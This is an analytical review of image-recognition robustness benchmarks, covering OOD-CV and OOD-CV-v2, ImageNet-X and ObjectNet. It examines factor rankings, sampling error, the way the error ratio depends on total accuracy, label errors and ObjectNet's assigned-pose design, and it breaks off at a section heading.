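From hardest to easiest, the factors in the 2022 edition ranked weather, shape, pose, texture, context. In OOD-CV-v2, the order is context, texture, shape, weather, pose.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. It is calculated from the number of places each factor moved, which is 4 for context, 3 for weather, 2 each for texture and pose, and 1 for shape. The squares of these numbers add up to 34, so the correlation for five factors is 1 − 6 × 34 / (5 × 24) = −0.7.

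A correlation based on five items is weak evidence of a real reversal. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 give −0.7 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much about 12% of the time. But if both editions measured the same five difficulties, the correlation should be close to 1, not −0.7.

### How much of the change is chance

If a network gets a share p of n pictures right, the standard error of its accuracy is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Doubling the standard error gives a rough 95% margin. The 2022 factor scores are each based on about 500 pictures, so their margin is about 4 points either way. The larger sets in OOD-CV-v2 reduce the margin to between 1.9 and 2.5 points for the five shared factors.

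The margins printed in the OOD-CV-v2 paper are much smaller, at 0.1 to 0.4 points for the ResNet-50, because they describe only the spread between repeated training runs tested on the same pictures. The sampling error shows how much the score would change if someone collected another 1,643 pictures in the same way. Comparing context with texture requires the sampling error, which is large enough that the 2.5-point gap between them could easily be chance, even though the printed margins make it look decisive.

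Between the two editions, the score for context fell by 13.6 points and the score for texture by 8.6. The margin of sampling error for each difference is about 4.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. The score for shape fell by 4.5 points, just outside its margin, while the scores for weather and pose each rose by 2.3, well within theirs. The ranking therefore reversed mainly because unusual contexts and textures became harder, and there is little sign that bad weather became easier.

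### Why context and texture became harder

The larger in-distribution test can't have caused the new order. It affects the size of the drops, but every drop is measured from the same in-distribution score, so the ranking stays the same. The new order is also unlikely to be a quirk of ResNet-50, because all six factors rank in the same order for the smaller MobileNetV3-Large in OOD-CV-v2.

The new pictures are a likely cause of the lower score. If the 2022 context pictures that the team kept still scored 78.7%, the new ones must have averaged only about 60% to bring the total down to 65.1%. Baidu may have returned stranger scenes, or the team may have already collected the milder ones in its 2021 searches.

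The class mix also changed. Buses rose from 4 of the 444 context pictures in 2022 to 289 of 1,643 in OOD-CV-v2, while dining tables fell from 13% to 2%. This could matter a good deal, because accuracy varies widely between classes. The network proposed in *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* correctly labelled 99% of bicycles in unusual contexts but 43% of motorbikes.

Zhao and colleagues also include, as an appendix, an unpublished paper by Artur Jesslen, Guofeng Zhang and others, who trained their own ResNet-50 to name an object and estimate its orientation at the same time. It scored 99.3% on ordinary PASCAL3D+ photographs. On unusual ones it scored 45.1% for context, 47.3% for weather, 48.3% for texture, 55.2% for shape and 61.2% for pose, which is a third ranking. The appendix describes OOD-CV as having five factors, which suggests but doesn't confirm that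 the test used the 2022 pictures. Either way, the scores are at least 12 points below those of the team's other ResNet-50 on every factor. Differences in training and preparation can evidently change a factor's score by more than the gaps between factors.

The pictures, the class mix and the recipe all changed between the two papers, so their effects can't be separated from the published results. Running the newer network on the 2022 pictures would isolate the effect of the recipe, and publishing accuracy for each class within each factor would let readers account for the class mix. Both would take little work compared with the 2,000 hours of annotation. Outside users have had the same difficulty. *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* attributes any differences between its OOD-CV results and the original ones to different versions of the dataset and to its own sparing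 use of augmentation and extra data. It used a version that the OOD-CV team had recommended.

### Sentences left over from 2022

The preprint's text often doesn't match its tables, sometimes because it reuses sentences from the first edition. The caption above the main results still describes classifiers as most affected by weather, although weather now has the second-smallest effect of the six factors. The passage on combined factors still gives the 2022 results for unusual poses and contexts, alongside new results that differ.

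Other errors are new. The text gives the drop for occlusion as 15.4 points, but 83.9 minus 58.5 is 25.4. It also gives AugMix's gain on context as 3.9 points, but the scores show 1.7. An instruction to add a discussion of PixMix, another augmentation method, was left in the text. The claim to have added 6,557 pictures also looks wrong, because that is exactly the total number of pictures for context, texture, shape and weather, including the old ones.

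In the abstract of the journal version, Zhao and colleagues repeat the preprint's main claims, including the 2022 claim that convolutional networks and transformers don't differ significantly in robustness. The preprint's appendix casts doubt on that claim, since the transformer Swin-T averaged 64.2% on the unusual images and the convolutional ResNet-50 averaged 51.4%. Pretraining may account for some of the gap, as Jesslen's team note that some of their comparison networks were pretrained on huge image collections.

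For anyone quoting a number, the tables are the safer source, and the edition matters as much as the number.

### Augmentation mostly helps with weather

The 2022 results suggested that augmentation, or training on altered copies of photographs, helps with appearance factors but not with geometric ones. Zhao and colleagues make the same claim for the new edition and say that augmentation slightly reduces performance on unusual shapes and poses in all their experiments. They tested style transfer and AugMix again and replaced adversarial training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with complex synthetic patterns such as fractals. The table gives the change in the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy, in percentage points.

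| Training method | In-distribution | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | −2.7 | −3.1 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| AugMix | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| PixMix | +1.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +4.1 | +1.3 |

For classification, the old claim holds only for weather, where PixMix recovers a third of the 12.4 points lost. PixMix's gain on context is barely larger than its gain on ordinary photographs, and it gains almost nothing on texture. Even style transfer adds only 0.7 points on texture, and it lowers every other score. AugMix and PixMix hardly change the scores for shape and pose, and don't lower them.

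The pattern is clearer in 3D pose estimation, where AugMix raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.1 points on texture, context and weather, and changed it by less than a point on shape and pose. In object detection, PixMix helped on every factor. Faster R-CNN gained 2.5 points on shape and 2.0 on pose, compared with 3.4 on texture, 4.3 on context, 6.4 on weather and 8.5 on occlusion. These gains differ in degree and don't divide the factors neatly into two groups.

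### Findings that hold in both editions

Every factor lowers accuracy in both editions, for classification, detection and 3D pose estimation. In classification, the five shared factors lower accuracy by 6.5 to 18.8 points, drops too large to be explained by sampling error.

In both editions, pictures with two unusual properties are harder than pictures with one. OOD-CV-v2 pairs each of shape and pose with each of texture, context, weather and occlusion. The classifier's accuracy on the eight pairs ranges from 36.7% to 51.4%. When pose and context are both unusual, accuracy is 43.5%, but subtracting the separate drops for pose and context from the in-distribution accuracy would predict 57.3%. Accuracy on all eight pairs is below the figure predicted this way, by 5.9 to 13.8 points. The paper does not give the source or number of these pictures, so, as with the 2022 result, the combined pictures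 may be unusual in other ways too.

Zhao and colleagues report that two unusual factors amplify each other in all three tasks. This fits detection, where Faster R-CNN's score falls from 40.6 to 7.6 when pose and context are both unusual. It fits 3D pose estimation less well, because the estimator's accuracy on pairs of unusual factors stays within about 4 points of what adding the two separate drops predicts, and is sometimes higher.

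OOD-CV-v2 presents models built around 3D shapes as the most promising way to handle geometric factors. NeMo, which fits a mesh of the object to the photograph, estimated the orientation of unusually shaped objects correctly 51.7% of the time, against 43.5% for the ordinary network. For unusual poses, the figures were 56.9% and 45.2%. The two models were within about a point of each other on texture, context and weather. Adding AugMix raised NeMo's accuracy in bad weather from 49.8% to 56.7%, so the two methods seem to work together.

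Both editions report this finding, but that hardly counts as a replication. The ordinary network's pose-estimation scores are identical in the two papers, although Zhao and colleagues say they reran every experiment on the enlarged dataset. Two different sets of pictures would not produce the same number for every factor. The new paper also gives NeMo's score on occlusion as 62.2% in one table and 50.8% in another.

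The results for two other 3D models are less clear-cut. RCNet, the subject of the appendix by Jesslen and others, classifies a photograph by fitting a box-shaped mesh for each class and choosing the class whose mesh fits best. It averaged 86.0% on the unusual pictures, against 51.4% for their ResNet-50, but its largest gains were on texture (42 points) and context (40), with smaller gains on shape (29) and pose (27). A mesh may help a classifier partly by teaching it to tell an object from its background, whatever the angle. The ResNet-50's low score also left plenty of room for improvement.

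The other model, C2F-NF, estimates an object's position as well as its orientation. Its estimated orientation was within 30 degrees of the true one for 39.4% of unusually shaped objects, compared with 40.0% for a method built on Faster R-CNN. For unusual poses, the figures were 15.9% and 14.6%, a smaller lead for C2F-NF than its 6.3 points on ordinary photographs. The paper also reports 15.9% for C2F-NF on unusual poses at the stricter limit of 10 degrees, where the other method scored 3.5%. One of the two 15.9% figures is probably a copying mistake, because C2F-NF's accuracy falls by more than half between the two limits on every other factor. If the 30-degree figure is wrong, C2F-NF may do better on unusual poses than the table shows.

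## ImageNet-X: labelling what is unusual in each ImageNet test photograph

Idrissi and colleagues at Meta's AI research lab labelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers already used as a test, and 12,000 random training photographs. They released the result, ImageNet-X, in November 2022 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2023. The labels cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including animals, which OOD-CV lacks. Anyone who has a network's answers on the validation set can work out its score on each factor without running the network again.

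### Sixteen boxes and three typical photographs

An annotator can't easily say what is unusual about a photograph of a cow seen on its own. The form therefore showed each photograph beside three prototypes, typical images of the same class that ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. The annotator ticked any of sixteen boxes for ways the photograph differed from the prototypes, wrote a short description, and then gave the main difference in a word or two.

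The paper's example is a photograph of a cow in the sea. The annotator ticked pose, background, colour, small size, partial view and blocking by another object. They described the picture as "cow in water at the beach" and summed up the difference as "beach, far-away".

The researchers chose the sixteen factors themselves, so they checked the list for gaps using the one-word summaries that annotators had written. The twenty most common summaries, which included "close-up", "top-view", "grass", "white" and "facing-left", each fitted one of the factors. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, since the annotators had just read the factors when they wrote their summaries.

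Because the prototypes were chosen using ResNet-50, what counts as "unusual" depends partly on what one network found easy. Idrissi and colleagues report that 115 networks more accurate than ResNet-50 labelled 99.4% of the prototypes correctly on average. The prototypes are therefore easy for networks in general, but they may still be poor examples of the training photographs. If the three prototypes for a dog breed all showed the head from the front, a dog standing sideways would count as having an unusual pose, even if the training set contained many sideways dogs.

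Networks seem to be trained on many ImageNet photographs whose pose differs from the prototypes, since annotators ticked pose for 86% of the random training photographs. In OOD-CV, an unusual pose is one that the team removed from the training set. A network could therefore do well on pose in ImageNet-X and badly on pose in OOD-CV.

### One top factor for each photograph

The annotators ticked an average of 2.4 boxes per validation photograph. For each of the sixteen factors, the table gives a definition, the number of validation photographs for which an annotator ticked it, and the number for which it became the "top factor", the single most important difference.

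| Factor | Difference from the prototypes | Ticked | Top factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | different pose, or different place in the frame | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | different background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | different pattern, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | different colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | distinct type or breed within the class | 3,606 | 586 |
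| Smaller | object fills only a small part of the scene | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | different shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Multiple objects | another prominent object in the picture | 1,837 | 41 |
| Partial view | edge of the frame cuts off part of the object | 1,504 | 640 |
| Texture | different texture, such as a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| Style | different picture style, such as a sketch | 574 | 44 |
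| Darker | darker lighting | 515 | 123 |
| Larger | object dominates the picture | 390 | 151 |
| Object blocking | another object hides part of it | 219 | 80 |
| Person blocking | a person or hand hides part of it | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | brighter lighting | 95 | 45 |

The researchers needed the extra step because two photographs of the same kind of object rarely share a pose or a background. Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the validation photographs and background for 71% (the paper's text gives about 80% for both). A model's score on the photographs ticked for pose is therefore almost the same as its total score, and an engineer can learn little about pose from it.

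Idrissi and colleagues chose the top factor using a ready-made language model from spaCy, a text-processing library. They used it to turn the annotator's written description and the name of each ticked factor into lists of numbers, then selected the factor whose numbers were closest to the description's.

This step relies on comparing words rather than judging the picture. Annotators ticked "multiple objects" for 1,837 photographs, but it became the top factor for only 41. Perhaps a second object is seldom the main difference, or perhaps people tend to describe such pictures in words closer to "background". Choosing a top factor also doesn't remove the other factors from the photograph. A shorn sheep on a beach may be filed under texture, but a network may get it wrong because of the odd background.

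Top factors are unevenly distributed. Pose or background is the top factor in 60% of all the photographs, while seven of the sixteen factors are each the top factor in 151 or fewer. Nearly 4,000 photographs have no top factor.

### One annotator for each photograph

A single trained annotator labelled each photograph. Several people reviewed a subset to check quality, but the researchers did not publish how often the reviewers agreed.

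The training photographs allow an indirect check. ImageNet's organisers gathered the training and validation photographs through the same kinds of search, so annotators should have ticked each factor about equally often in both sets. They ticked pattern for 57% of the training photographs and 31% of the validation photographs, and small objects for 10% of the training photographs and 6% of the validation photographs. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the two distributions are similar, citing a chi-squared test with p < 0.01, but such a small p-value normally indicates a difference.

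Some of the gap may be real. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, cite earlier evidence that ImageNet's training and validation photographs differ more than their common origin suggests. But "pattern" is nearly twice as common in one set as in the other, so the annotators probably also had different ideas of when to tick it.

Where the annotators live could also affect the labels. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) used a similar sixteen-factor form, with ten annotators from a vendor in South East Asia. To check the object names separately, its team recruited 44 people in five countries and asked one person per country about each picture. They disagreed about some classes and suggested other names. If people in different countries disagree about what an object is, they may well disagree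 about how unusual it looks, and ImageNet-X records one person's view of each photograph.

### The error ratio and its two forms

Idrissi and colleagues compare a network's error rate on the photographs with a given factor to its error rate on the whole validation set:

error ratio = (1 − factor score) / (1 − total score)

Suppose a network mislabels 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs (20%) and 113 of the 283 photographs whose top factor is texture (about 40%). Its error ratio for texture is 2, because it fails twice as often on photographs with unusual textures as on photographs in general. A network with the same error rate for every factor would have a ratio of 1 for each.

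Comparing a factor's share of the mistakes with its share of the photographs gives the same ratio. Texture photographs make up 0.57% of the validation set (283 of 50,000) but 1.13% of the network's mistakes (113 of 10,000), which is again twice as much. The two calculations must agree because of the definition of conditional probability. The ratio defined above is P(wrong | factor) / P(wrong), where P(wrong | factor) is the probability of a mistake on a photograph with that factor. This equals P(wrong and factor) / (P(factor) × P(wrong)). Since P(wrong and factor) / P(wrong) is P(factor | wrong), the factor's share of the mistakes, the ratio equals P(factor | wrong) / P(factor).

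Both forms of the ratio limit how high it can go. A network can't get more than 100% of a factor's photographs wrong, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the total error rate. That limit is 6.3 for a network with 84% total accuracy and 3.0 for one with 67%. A factor also can't account for more than 100% of the mistakes, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the factor's share of the photographs. If researchers used every tick, pose could never score above 1.25, even if a network made all its mistakes on unusual poses.

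Because each photograph has at most one top factor, the average of the ratios, weighted by the number of photographs in each group, is always 1 (counting the photographs without a top factor as a group). Pose and background are so common that they largely determine the average against which the rare factors look hard. When Idrissi and colleagues describe networks as robust to pose, they mean that networks make fewer mistakes on photographs whose top factor is pose than on the rest of the test set. They do not compare these photographs with others of the same objects in a typical pose.

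### Weaknesses that 2,200 networks share

The team calculated error ratios for more than 2,200 trained networks. Some had learned from ImageNet's labels, some from larger collections, some through training meant to make them more robust, and some by self-supervision, which uses images without labels. All four groups had similar ratios, highest on texture, subcategory and occlusion and lowest on pose and pattern. The self-supervised networks did slightly better on several factors, including texture and colour.

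Across 209 of the networks, a network's total score predicted its factor scores well. Even as total accuracy rose, most networks kept struggling with subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape. The best networks had nearly closed the gap for style and for objects partly hidden by a person. Some of the link between total and factor scores is unavoidable, because the labelled photographs are the test set itself and a network with a perfect total must have perfect factor scores.

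Networks trained on larger collections scored higher across the factors. Robustness training methods such as CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training photograph into another, didn't significantly improve factor scores. OOD-CV also found that such methods had marginal effects.

For example, Idrissi and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer (ViT), a transformer that relates each patch of a photograph to all the others. Its overall accuracy was 84%, an error rate of 16%. On photographs marked for texture, occlusion or subcategory, its error rate was 2.02 to 2.11 times as high, or 32% to 34%.

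The three factors can't be ranked from these figures because sampling error is large enough to change their order. If the ViT's error rate on texture is about 34%, the standard error with only 283 photographs is 2.8 points, or 0.18 in the ratio. For the 80 photographs in which another object blocks the view, the standard error in the ratio is 0.33. Sampling error is still too small to explain why the three factors appear harder than average.

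Finer comparisons depend on very few photographs. SimCLR, a self-supervised network, had a ratio of 1.22 for multiple objects, against 2.03 for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Multiple objects is the top factor in 41 photographs. For a network that gets a quarter of all photographs wrong, each of the 41 changes the ratio by about 0.1, so the gap comes to about eight photographs.

The team also sorted the classes into 17 groups, such as dogs, snakes, vessels and commodities (clothing and household goods). The ViT's weaknesses varied by group. It had trouble with partly hidden snakes and vessels, dark or stylised pictures of commodities, and dogs that were photographed among other objects or were of an unusual type for their breed. These samples are also tiny. Object blocking is the top factor in 80 photographs, an average of fewer than five per group.

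The factors are confounded with object class. Photographs of dogs vary in pose and background more than those of other classes, and photographs of commodities vary in pattern and colour. The pose photographs therefore include relatively many dogs and the pattern photographs relatively many household goods, so a difference between the two factor scores may be partly a difference between dogs and household goods.

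### Augmentation and its side effects

Idrissi and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on three augmentations. They trained many ResNet-50 networks with the same recipe and order of photographs, varying only the strength of one augmentation and the random starting point. Random cropping trains the network on a randomly chosen part of each photograph. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes removes all colour. Gaussian blur smooths away fine detail.

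Each augmentation lowered the error ratio for the factors it imitates. Stronger cropping helped with pose and partial views, colour jitter with unusual colours and dark pictures, and blur with texture. Each also raised the ratio for a factor it had no obvious connection with, which was subcategory for cropping and pose for both colour jitter and blur. The researchers suggest that augmentation may be unable to improve robustness on every factor at once.

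Colour jitter had a small effect on pose. The ratio rose from roughly 0.78 to 0.82, so the network still made fewer mistakes on these photographs than on the test set as a whole.

The ratio can also rise without more mistakes on pose. Suppose a network gets 24% of all photographs wrong and 18.7% of the photographs whose top factor is pose, which gives a ratio of 0.78. If colour jitter lowered the total error rate to 22.8% without changing any answers on the pose photographs, the ratio would rise to 0.82. Because the ratios have to average 1, any training method that lowers some of them must raise others.

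The experiment therefore shows that pose makes up a larger share of the mistakes after colour jitter. It does not show that colour jitter makes networks worse at recognising objects in unusual poses, because the team did not report accuracy on those photographs. OOD-CV-v2 does report accuracy, and there AugMix and PixMix hardly changed the classifier's score on pose.

### CLIP and supervised networks

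Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, used ImageNet-X to compare supervised and CLIP training. They tested two versions each of a ViT and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The supervised versions learned from ImageNet's labels, and both had a total score of 85.5%. The CLIP versions learned from 400 million captioned web images and classified the photographs zero-shot. Their total scores were 67.0% for the ViT and 66.3% for the ConvNeXt.

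The CLIP models had lower error ratios, particularly on shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darker pictures. Vishniakov and colleagues call this a significant advantage and think CLIP's more varied training data probably explains it. They also mention the gap of more than 18 points in overall accuracy, but don't work out how it affects the ratio.

A model's overall accuracy strongly affects its error ratio. For example, a supervised model with 85.5% accuracy overall and 70% on some factor would have an error ratio of 30 / 14.5 = 2.07. A CLIP model with 67.0% overall and 50% on the same factor would have a ratio of 50 / 33 = 1.52. The CLIP model looks more robust, although it gets 50% of these photographs wrong instead of 30%, and its accuracy drops by 17 points instead of 15.5.

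The general reason is that the error rate on a factor equals the total error rate plus the drop, so

error ratio = 1 + drop / total error rate

A 10-point drop in accuracy gives a ratio of 1.69 if the total error rate is 14.5%, and 1.30 if it is 33%. Mistakes on ordinary photographs raise the total error rate, which is the denominator, and so make a model look more robust.

Vishniakov and colleagues published one error ratio for each of several model sizes, apparently the plain average over the sixteen factors. Subtracting 1 from a model's ratio and multiplying by its total error rate gives its average drop in accuracy.

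| Training | Design and size | Total score (%) | Error ratio | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ConvNeXt, base | 85.5 | 1.43 | 6.2 |
| Supervised | ViT, base | 85.5 | 1.45 | 6.5 |
| Supervised | ConvNeXt, large | 86.6 | 1.47 | 6.3 |
| Supervised | ViT, large | 87.0 | 1.49 | 6.4 |
| Supervised | ConvNeXt, huge | 87.0 | 1.50 | 6.5 |
| Supervised | ViT, huge | 87.2 | 1.50 | 6.4 |
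| CLIP | ConvNeXt, base | 66.3 | 1.23 | 7.8 |
| CLIP | ViT, base | 67.0 | 1.19 | 6.3 |
| CLIP | ConvNeXt, large | 75.2 | 1.26 | 6.4 |
| CLIP | ViT, large | 74.8 | 1.33 | 8.3 |
| CLIP | ConvNeXt, huge | 78.6 | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| CLIP | ViT, huge | 77.3 | 1.31 | 7.0 |

The supervised models lose 6.2 to 6.5 points on average and the CLIP models lose 6.3 to 8.3, so CLIP has no advantage when the loss is measured in points. The CLIP ratios also rise with model size, from about 1.2 to 1.3. A smaller denominator is enough to explain most of this rise, which would otherwise suggest that the larger, more accurate models are less robust. The larger CLIP models also trained on a different and bigger collection, which could have had some effect.

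CLIP models may lose slightly fewer points than supervised models of similar accuracy. Among the supervised models, the less accurate ones lose more points. The smallest supervised ConvNeXt, with a total score of 82.9% and a ratio of 1.48, loses 8.2 points on average. The huge CLIP ConvNeXt has a lower total score, 78.6%, but loses only 6.8. However, the CLIP model has twelve times as many parameters. Until models matched in both accuracy and size are compared, ImageNet-X gives little support to the claim that CLIP training makes a model more robust to unusual factors.

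Texture was the worst factor for all four main models. The problem with the denominator doesn't affect this finding, because each model's ratios share a denominator and so rank the factors in the same order as its error rates. But the finding depends on the same few hundred photographs for all four models, so if something other than texture made those photographs hard, it would have affected every model.

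### Wrong labels among the hardest photographs

Wrong ImageNet labels are one possible explanation for why networks do worse on some factors than others. Idrissi and colleagues compared the original labels with a later relabelling of the validation set and found the original labels least accurate on the factors where networks did worst.

Recent work increases the concern about wrong labels in ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators go through the validation set again and draw a box around every object that a person notices at once, and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to examine the mistakes of 66 supervised classifiers. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of all photographs, 28% of those that one ResNet-50 misclassifies, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers misclassify.

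An example from Volkov and colleagues suggests how this could affect ImageNet-X. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper in ImageNet shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. An annotator comparing it with three horned vipers might reasonably tick subcategory or pattern. ImageNet counts the correct answer, "sidewinder", as a mistake, and ImageNet-X then attributes the mistake to that factor. Something similar can happen with multiple objects and object blocking, because a network marked wrong may have correctly named the object in front.

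Volkov and colleagues include ImageNet-X among the projects that build on ImageNet without re-examining its labels. Nobody appears to have recalculated the ImageNet-X ratios with the corrected labels, though these cover the same 50,000 photographs. Recalculating them would show how much of the weakness on texture and subcategory remains.

Wrong labels also complicate the comparison with CLIP. Supervised networks learn how ImageNet uses its labels, including some odd uses, while a zero-shot model has only the class names, which Volkov and colleagues say often misrepresent the pictures. Correcting the validation labels raised the accuracy of SigLIP2, a newer image-text model from Google, by 2.6 points, but that of the best supervised network by only 0.05. Some of the CLIP models' errors on ordinary photographs are probably naming problems of this kind, which lower the models' error ratios.

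### Newer models on related labels

Nobody seems to have published ImageNet-X scores for the web-trained models of 2025 and 2026. The closest results come from Volkov and colleagues, who describe their work as extending the idea behind ImageNet-X and labelled several attributes of their own. One attribute, rendition, covers toys, drawings and other imitations of the real object, and overlaps with style in ImageNet-X. Another, text recognition, covers objects that a person can identify only by reading words in the picture.

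The table covers photographs that contain a single ImageNet class, and the scores use the corrected labels. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI chatbot model that accepts images, and EffNetV2 is a supervised convolutional network.

| Model | All such photographs (%) | Renditions (%) | Error ratio, renditions | Text recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 1.10 | 87.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 1.39 | 96.5 |
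| DINOv3 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 1.66 | 90.1 |
| EffNetV2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | 1.87 | 82.0 |

Volkov and colleagues note that models like GPT-5.4 lose the least accuracy on renditions and suggest that learning from language helps. GPT-5.4 has the smallest drop and the lowest ratio, but it gets more renditions wrong than any other model in the table, so the total score again matters alongside the ratio.

SigLIP2, DINOv3 and EffNetV2 are easier to compare, because their total scores are within half a point of each other. On the 284 photographs that require reading, SigLIP2 scores 6 points higher than DINOv3 and 14 points higher than EffNetV2. In 2022, Idrissi and colleagues found that all kinds of networks had similar weaknesses, but their sixteen factors didn't include reading. The new attributes don't include texture, pose or background, so they can't show whether texture is still the hardest factor for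 these models.

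## ObjectNet, turntables and drones: photographing objects in assigned poses

OOD-CV and ImageNet-X both start from existing photographs. People seldom photograph a chair lying on its back or a kettle on a bed, so such pictures are scarce on the web. OOD-CV's team had to build its pose test partly by withholding some poses from training. For ObjectNet (NeurIPS 2019), Barbu and colleagues instead told people how to place each object and asked them to photograph it. Other teams have put toys on turntables or flown drones around objects.

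### What the app asked workers to do

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took the ObjectNet photographs in their own homes. A phone app offered each worker ten kinds of household object, each described in one to four words. It showed no example pictures, because examples might have led workers to choose similar-looking objects. The worker picked something they owned or asked for ten more choices. The app offered less-photographed kinds more often, which kept the classes roughly equal in size.

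The app then randomly assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the app drew a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's normal position to the assigned one. The box then stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the real object with it. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees.

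ObjectNet began with a list of 420 household objects. The team removed 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, private, alive or confusing to describe, and 52 that too few people owned. Of the remaining 313 classes, 113 are also in ImageNet, so researchers can test ImageNet-trained networks on them without further training.

5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team discarded almost half. In 23% of the photographs, workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Another 20% came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers share the same rooms. The team kept 50,000 photographs, the same number as in ImageNet's validation set. A photograph took about a minute and a half on average and workers earned about $10 an hour, so wages for the whole collection probably came to around $24,000.

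Random assignment works here as it does in a drug trial. If kettles are randomly assigned to the kitchen or the bedroom, the two groups of photographs should otherwise be alike, and any difference in accuracy is probably due to the room. Barbu and colleagues warn that the control is imperfect because some objects are easier to turn than others, so the poses still depend partly on the class. The team did not control colour, shape or material, and it discarded some photographs after the app had made its assignments.

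Because ObjectNet assigns rooms at random, about a quarter of its kettles appear in kitchens. Its total score therefore averages results from ordinary and unusual arrangements, whereas OOD-CV's context score covers only unusual ones.

### A loss of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet and published between 2012 and 2018. On the 113 classes the two datasets share, all six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, got 29% of the ObjectNet photographs right. Later networks did better on both tests, but the gap stayed about the same size. In a preliminary check, seven people who listed the objects they could see in ObjectNet photographs were right about 95% of the time.

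These networks are now outdated, and none was trained on broad web data. The drop in accuracy also can't be attributed to pose, viewpoint and room alone, because ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in other ways. Its photographs were taken with phones, often in dim rooms, and show whatever objects people had at hand.

Barbu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each assigned property using ResNet-152. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by accuracy, then averaged the best rooms of all the classes, the second-best rooms, and so on. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms and for viewpoints, and 20 for rotations. They argue that average accuracy would be nearly the same at every rank if these properties made no difference.

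But ranking produces a gap even when there is no real difference. If you rolled four dice for each class and ranked them, the average highest roll would be well above the average lowest. The size of this effect depends on how many photographs each score is based on. The 113 classes have 18,574 photographs, or about 164 per class. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the gap chance would produce if a property had no effect.

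| Assigned property | Settings | Photographs per class in each setting | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 4 | 41 | 15 | 12 to 15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 15 | 9 to 10 |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | 20 | over 50 |

An accuracy of 29% on 41 photographs has a standard error of 7.1 points. The highest and lowest of four such scores differ by about 14.6 points on average, or 2.06 standard errors. The lower estimates take into account that the network scored over 60% on some classes and under 5% on others.

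By this estimate, the gap for rooms is about what chance would produce, so it isn't evidence that the room matters. The viewpoint probably matters, but by less than 15 points. The reported gap for rotations is much smaller than chance would produce if the team had ranked all 50 separately, so they presumably grouped the rotations, though the paper doesn't explain how.

One could easily repair the analysis by finding the best room for each class using half the photographs, then measuring that room's advantage on the other half, where chance is no more likely to favour it than any other room. Comparing all kitchen photographs with all bedroom photographs, regardless of class, would give a sampling margin of only about 2 points, but would miss effects that differ by class, since a bedroom is an unusual place for a kettle but a normal one for a pillow.

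Barbu and colleagues also write that keeping only the better-performing conditions mostly restores accuracy to ImageNet levels. They don't give the accuracy on those photographs, and this choice has the same flaw of selecting conditions by their scores.

Their other experiment retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of ObjectNet's own photographs. If ObjectNet were hard only because its photographs have an unfamiliar overall look, a few examples should have fixed most of the problem. Accuracy on the 113 classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight photographs per class typically added about 37 points. The team concludes that the controls, not the particular look of the photographs, make ObjectNet hard.

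The experiment shows that the problem is hard to fix. But eight photographs can't cover 50 rotations, and retraining the last layer only reweights the features the network already extracts. If a toaster next to the kettle distorts those features, the new layer still has to use them. So clutter could explain the result as well as pose could.

### Which labels are public

Calculating a score for each factor in ObjectNet requires knowing the rotation, viewpoint and room of each photograph. The app recorded all three, and Barbu and colleagues write that the project's website offers the photographs with "additional per-image annotations", but don't list the annotations. Hugging Face's copy, *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)*, adds the matching ImageNet classes to each photograph, but its description doesn't mention rotation, viewpoint or room. Someone working from that copy can calculate total and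 per-class scores, but apparently not factor scores.

ObjectNet's licence forbids using the photographs to adjust any model, and the team put a thin red border around each one so that people could recognise test pictures on the web. The border is two pixels wide in the original files, although their description says one. It matters more now than it did in 2019, because a company that collects billions of images from the web may pick up ObjectNet by accident, and the border makes its photographs easy to find. However, outsiders can search only public collections for the border, and many web-trained models learned from private ones.

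### What returns after cropping

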